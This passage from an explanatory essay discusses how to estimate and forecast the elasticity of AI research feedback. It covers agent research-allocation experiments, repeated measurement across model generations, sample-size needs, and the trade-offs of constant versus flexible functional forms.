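Other experiments kept the budget fixed and changed how agents spent it. *PrimeScientist* (2026) varied only the rule for dividing effort among research plans, and its method needed fewer attempts than another system to get comparable results. *ROAR* (2026) used records of earlier research runs to simulate when to abandon a run and start a new one. On a polyomino puzzle, this raised the best score by an average of 18.9 points (95 percent interval 11.6 to 25.6) without extra iterations. On a knapsack problem the gain was similar, but the interval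 included zero.

These experiments suggest that an elasticity depends on how a laboratory organises its work, so a company that learned to manage its agents better would need to measure its elasticity again. The experiments don't measure how well researchers can replace compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies as future work.

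### Measuring again with each generation

If an elasticity changes, a forecaster can keep re-estimating it. Growiec and Muck did this for σ between American capital and labour, using overlapping 45-year windows, and found a clear decline. AI companies release new models every few months, so AI forecasters would need much faster measurements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, arguably the most important empirical task is to estimate the strength of the AI research feedback, track it over time, and extrapolate when it might pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

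Their threshold is a 15 percent gain in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with a rough average of 9 percent since early 2025. Suppose three successive generations measured 5, 8 and 11 percent. A straight line would put the next generation at 14 percent, just below the threshold. If the figure instead grew by the same proportion each time, the next would be about 16 percent, just above it. The forecast again depends on the choice of curve, but it reaches only one generation ahead, so the next measurement would soon show which curve was closer.

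The measurements would have to be precise. Two models one index point apart would differ by 9 or 15 percent in their effect on research effort. If researchers' output varied as much as in the earlier example, distinguishing 9 percent from 15 would take about 2,600 researchers per group. With models five points apart, about 100 per group would be enough, but the result would be an average over all five points and could hide a recent rise. Testing the same researchers with both models would help, provided they didn't learn too much from the first attempt.

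Between measurements, forecasters can report results for several functional forms. This takes almost no extra work and shows how far ahead the forecast is reliable. In the three-curve example, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by 8 percent when the input doubles and by a factor of two when it rises tenfold. A forecaster could publish a single number for the first case and a range for the second. For a thousandfold increase, the range is so wide that more evidence about σ would be more useful than a better estimate of today's slope.

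Modellers have known for decades that the choice of functional form matters. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* describes a 1981 study in which Reister and Edmonds replaced a CES function with a translog in a simple model of an economy. The results differed substantially once the economy moved away from the benchmark that both versions matched. A range of results across functional forms isn't a confidence interval, because the forecaster chooses which forms to include, and all of them may leave out the same thing, such as AI learning to do new tasks.

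### The case for constant elasticities

A constant elasticity is useful because anyone can see what the modeller assumed, change one number and work out the new forecast. In *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, Narayanan and Pace (2025) assume that the quality-adjusted price of AI work falls by a constant percentage for each percent of added compute, and that σ between AI and human work is constant. The ratio of AI work to human work is then a power of compute, and AI's share of the market follows an S-shaped curve. If the price exponent is 0.3 and σ is 2, for example, ten times the compute raises the ratio about fourfold. They add that the same relationship can hold with a variable σ.

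A constant elasticity also takes less data to estimate, so the estimates are more stable. In the table of American forecasts, changing the estimation method moves the CES forecast from 1.9 to 3.0, while the forecast from the function in which σ depends on capital per worker goes from 1.1 to 115. The flexible function is more realistic in principle, but there is too little data to estimate its extra parameter well. A modeller who expects only modest changes would often do better with a constant σ, even though it is slightly wrong.

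Some elasticities do seem nearly constant over a very wide range. The best example in AI is the Epoch index, which rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. With the slope of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times the compute adds about 15 points. At the historical growth of four to five times a year, compute alone would add 9 to 10.5 points annually. The data already cover many tenfold increases in compute, so extending the line by one more is a much smaller extrapolation than applying a σ estimated from factories to a thousandfold increase in AI researchers.

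Estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are scarce and uncertain, so the evidence for this relationship is weakest for the newest models. The line also describes the effect of adding compute. Better algorithms may work differently, because much of their past benefit seems to have depended on growing scale. A constant elasticity is therefore reasonable for forecasting the effect of the next tenfold increase in training compute, but less reliable for forecasting progress if compute stays fixed and only the algorithms improve.
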